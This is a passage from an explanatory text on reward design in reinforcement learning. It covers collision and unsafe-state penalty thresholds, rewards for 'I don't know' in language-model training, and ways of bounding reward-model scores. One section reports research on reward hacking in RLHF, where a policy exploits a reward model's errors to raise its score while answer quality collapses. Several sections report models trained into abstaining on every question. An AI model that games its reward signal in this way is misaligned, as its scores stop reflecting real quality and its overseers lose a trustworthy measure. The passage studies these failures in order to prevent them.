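*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this for driving by comparing a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and staying parked. Suppose a success is worth 1 more than staying parked and a crash is worth K less. As with the confidence targets for language models, driving and staying parked are equally good at a chance of success p when K is p/(1 − p). A designer who would rather keep the car parked than accept more than one crash in 10,000 trips therefore needs a penalty of 9,999. Published reward functions fall far short of this. Of nine that the paper could check, seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would have favored driving over staying parked for a driver who crashed about 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the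 United States.

If the aim is to make a bad outcome as unlikely as possible, whatever that costs the task, there is a different threshold. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate the reward for entering an unsafe end state as

$$\bar R = (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

or the lowest ordinary reward, if that is lower still. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and D is the longest the agent can expect to take to reach an end state. C measures how much its choices affect the chance of ending safely. In their simplest example, each move costs 1, the goal is two moves away and an unsafe state is one move away. D is 2 and C is 1, so the threshold is −2. With a penalty of 1, the agent ends the episode quickly in the unsafe state, and with any penalty above 2 it walks to the goal. In a grid with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that small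 penalties led to more falls and large ones to slower learning. Once a penalty is past the threshold, making it larger only slows learning.

When later rewards count for less, a penalty that comes after a delay has to be larger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as one the agent can never leave, with a penalty at every step from then on. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If an unsafe action could bring ten steps at the highest reward before the penalties begin, a penalty of about 0.11 per step is enough to make every safe action better. With 100 such steps, the penalty has to be about 1.7.

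A penalty of the right size can still prevent an agent from learning the intended policy. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on logic puzzles. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −λ, so answering earned more on average than abstaining when the model's chance of being right was above λ/(1 + λ). They used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, so the updates reflected the full size of the penalty.

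| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 15% wrong, almost never abstains |
| 1 to 5 | 50% to 83% | Under 2% wrong |
| 10 | 91% | Under 1% wrong |
| 20 | 95% | Always abstains |

The model trained with a penalty of 20 had not found the best policy. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained with a penalty of 10 by deducting 20 points for each mistake, it averaged 0.56 per puzzle, while always abstaining earns 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 had also nearly got stuck abstaining. It abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300.

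*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests, but does not test, starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as driving improves. The stalled puzzle model shows why this might help. The runway example also supports it, because small changes in reward keep a critic's errors small. The gradual increase would not help if the algorithm later divided the penalty back down, as in the group of eight programs. A designer who wants a large penalty to have its full effect should avoid that division or apply the weight after it, as with separate normalization.

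Stating the penalty in the prompt is a weak substitute for training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models still rarely abstained. The researchers also trained one model on mathematics problems with a penalty that varied between prompts and was stated in each one. It abstained only 8 percentage points more often at the highest penalty than at the lowest. The difference was 34 percentage points across models that were each trained with a single penalty.

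### Bounding a reward model's scores

Large positive rewards need attention too, especially when they come from a reward model whose high scores may reflect its own errors. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of transforming such scores before training a language model with two billion parameters. Their own method subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the difference through a sigmoid function:

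$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-s_{\text{ref}})}}$$

An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher earns 0.98. Another 4 points would add less than 0.02. Training used PPO, with one pass through the data. The next table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before this training, after correcting for length.

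| Treatment of the scores | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the running mean. As the model exploited the reward model, its scores rose and raised the mean, so the clipped reward could keep rising. The two successful methods use more stable points of comparison, the reference answer in one and the lowest score seen so far in the other.

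The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that much of the benefit comes from giving the critic rewards it can predict. One of the four base models they tested, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not collapse even with raw scores. The sigmoid only slightly improved the best version of a model reached during training. Its main benefit was to let training run longer before quality fell, so the stopping point doesn't have to be chosen as precisely.

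Scale still matters when the reward is bounded. If a reward model's scores were ten times larger, the sigmoid would be close to a step function from 0 to 1, so small differences from the reference would count almost as much as large ones.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Mohamadi and colleagues gave abstention a reward of 0, which loses no generality when each question is a separate episode. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns −1. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward and doubling the results gives 1, 0 and −3. The best policy is the same, and GRPO would compute the same advantages. With abstention fixed at 0 and a correct answer at 1, the only number left to choose is the penalty for a wrong answer.

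In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions with documents to consult. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% before training to 19.4%. They then varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty, with abstaining at 0 | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
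|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining works best, but they judged the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is what that reward trains for. If each abstention counted as half a correct answer, the last model would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The results support setting the penalty for mistakes according to how much harm they would do, rather than using a penalty of 1 in every case.

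The same rewards can also produce very different behaviour in different models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Before training, when they had to answer, the 2-billion-parameter model was right 47% of the time and the 4-billion-parameter model 68%.

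| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Smaller model abstains | Larger model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The difference makes sense if the models are poor at telling which questions they will get right. At a threshold of 50%, a model that is right 47% of the time should then abstain on every question, and one that is right 68% of the time should answer every question. The percentages are rough because there were about 100 test questions, but the gap at a reward of zero is too large to be explained by which questions happened to be chosen.

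A reward also can't affect abstention unless the model sometimes abstains. On open-ended mathematics problems, the smaller model almost never said "I don't know" before training, and it never did after training with a reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues first trained a copy to imitate answers that included "I don't know", then trained it with the same reward. That copy abstained on 81% of problems.

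*KARL* (2026) describes the opposite failure, an "abstention trap" early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups, abstaining always has a positive advantage. Once the model abstains on everything, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. A smaller penalty for wrong answers would not help in groups of wrong answers and abstentions, because GRPO cancels the size of the gap between two rewards.

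Some researchers therefore set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. If p is the model's estimated chance of being right, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) starts from a reward of 1 − p for abstaining, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive 1 − 2p in *TIAR*, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Both formulas keep the threshold at a p of 50%, where answering and abstaining are equally good. But they change the margin, so that abstaining earns much more than guessing on a hopeless question and much less than answering on an easy one.

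Pan and colleagues point out that under GRPO, the adjustment can also reduce the advantage of correct answers. Suppose a group has one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, so p is 25%. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 raises the group's mean and spread, and the correct answer's advantage falls from 1.89 to 1.26. They instead leave the rewards unchanged and add the adjustment to the abstentions' advantages after normalization. This beat the fixed zero reward on 17 of 31 test sets in a single training run, which is too small a margin to justify the added complexity.

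*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a more generous reward, giving 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model that always abstained would therefore earn the maximum reward. The trained model nevertheless abstained on only 55% of questions in one test and 28% in another, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper's explanation is that the model could gain most of the reward with little change to its behaviour, by still giving the answers it was confident of. That outcome depends on training stopping before the model learns to always abstain. Giving zero for abstaining and a chosen penalty for wrong answers avoids this dependence.

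### When animals and training point in different directions

For reward models, the result of Fu and colleagues' training experiment should decide whether to rescale every reward by recent experience. Standardizing by a running mean and spread, the tested treatment closest to such rescaling, did no better than raw scores. Animals and people adjust to the range of rewards around them, which seems to favour rescaling. But a reward model's scores can become a worse guide to quality as a policy learns to raise them, whereas food remains as good a guide to nutrition when a rat gets better at finding it. Adaptive rescaling has worked well where the reward is accurate and the tasks merely use different units, as with Atari scores.

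Designers have no reason to reward good behaviour only some of the time to make it last if the model's weights will not change after training. Rats rewarded this way keep responding for longer once rewards stop, but a model with fixed weights cannot lose the behaviour through extinction. Withholding rewards also makes training less effective. When Rad and colleagues' checker missed 70% of correct programs, their model solved 16.0% of test problems instead of 20.8%. The animal evidence would be more relevant if the model kept learning after deployment, but part of the rats' persistence seems to depend on frustration, which the update rules do not include.

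The policy-gradient update rule gives no reason to expect that smaller rewards will produce a stronger attachment. The update has no counterpart to the starlings' hunger or to the need for an excuse that may have influenced Festinger and Carlsmith's students, so a smaller reward can only weaken the update or leave it unchanged. A language model that reads about its own rewards could in principle reason about them as the students did, but a designer would need evidence from such models before relying on that.
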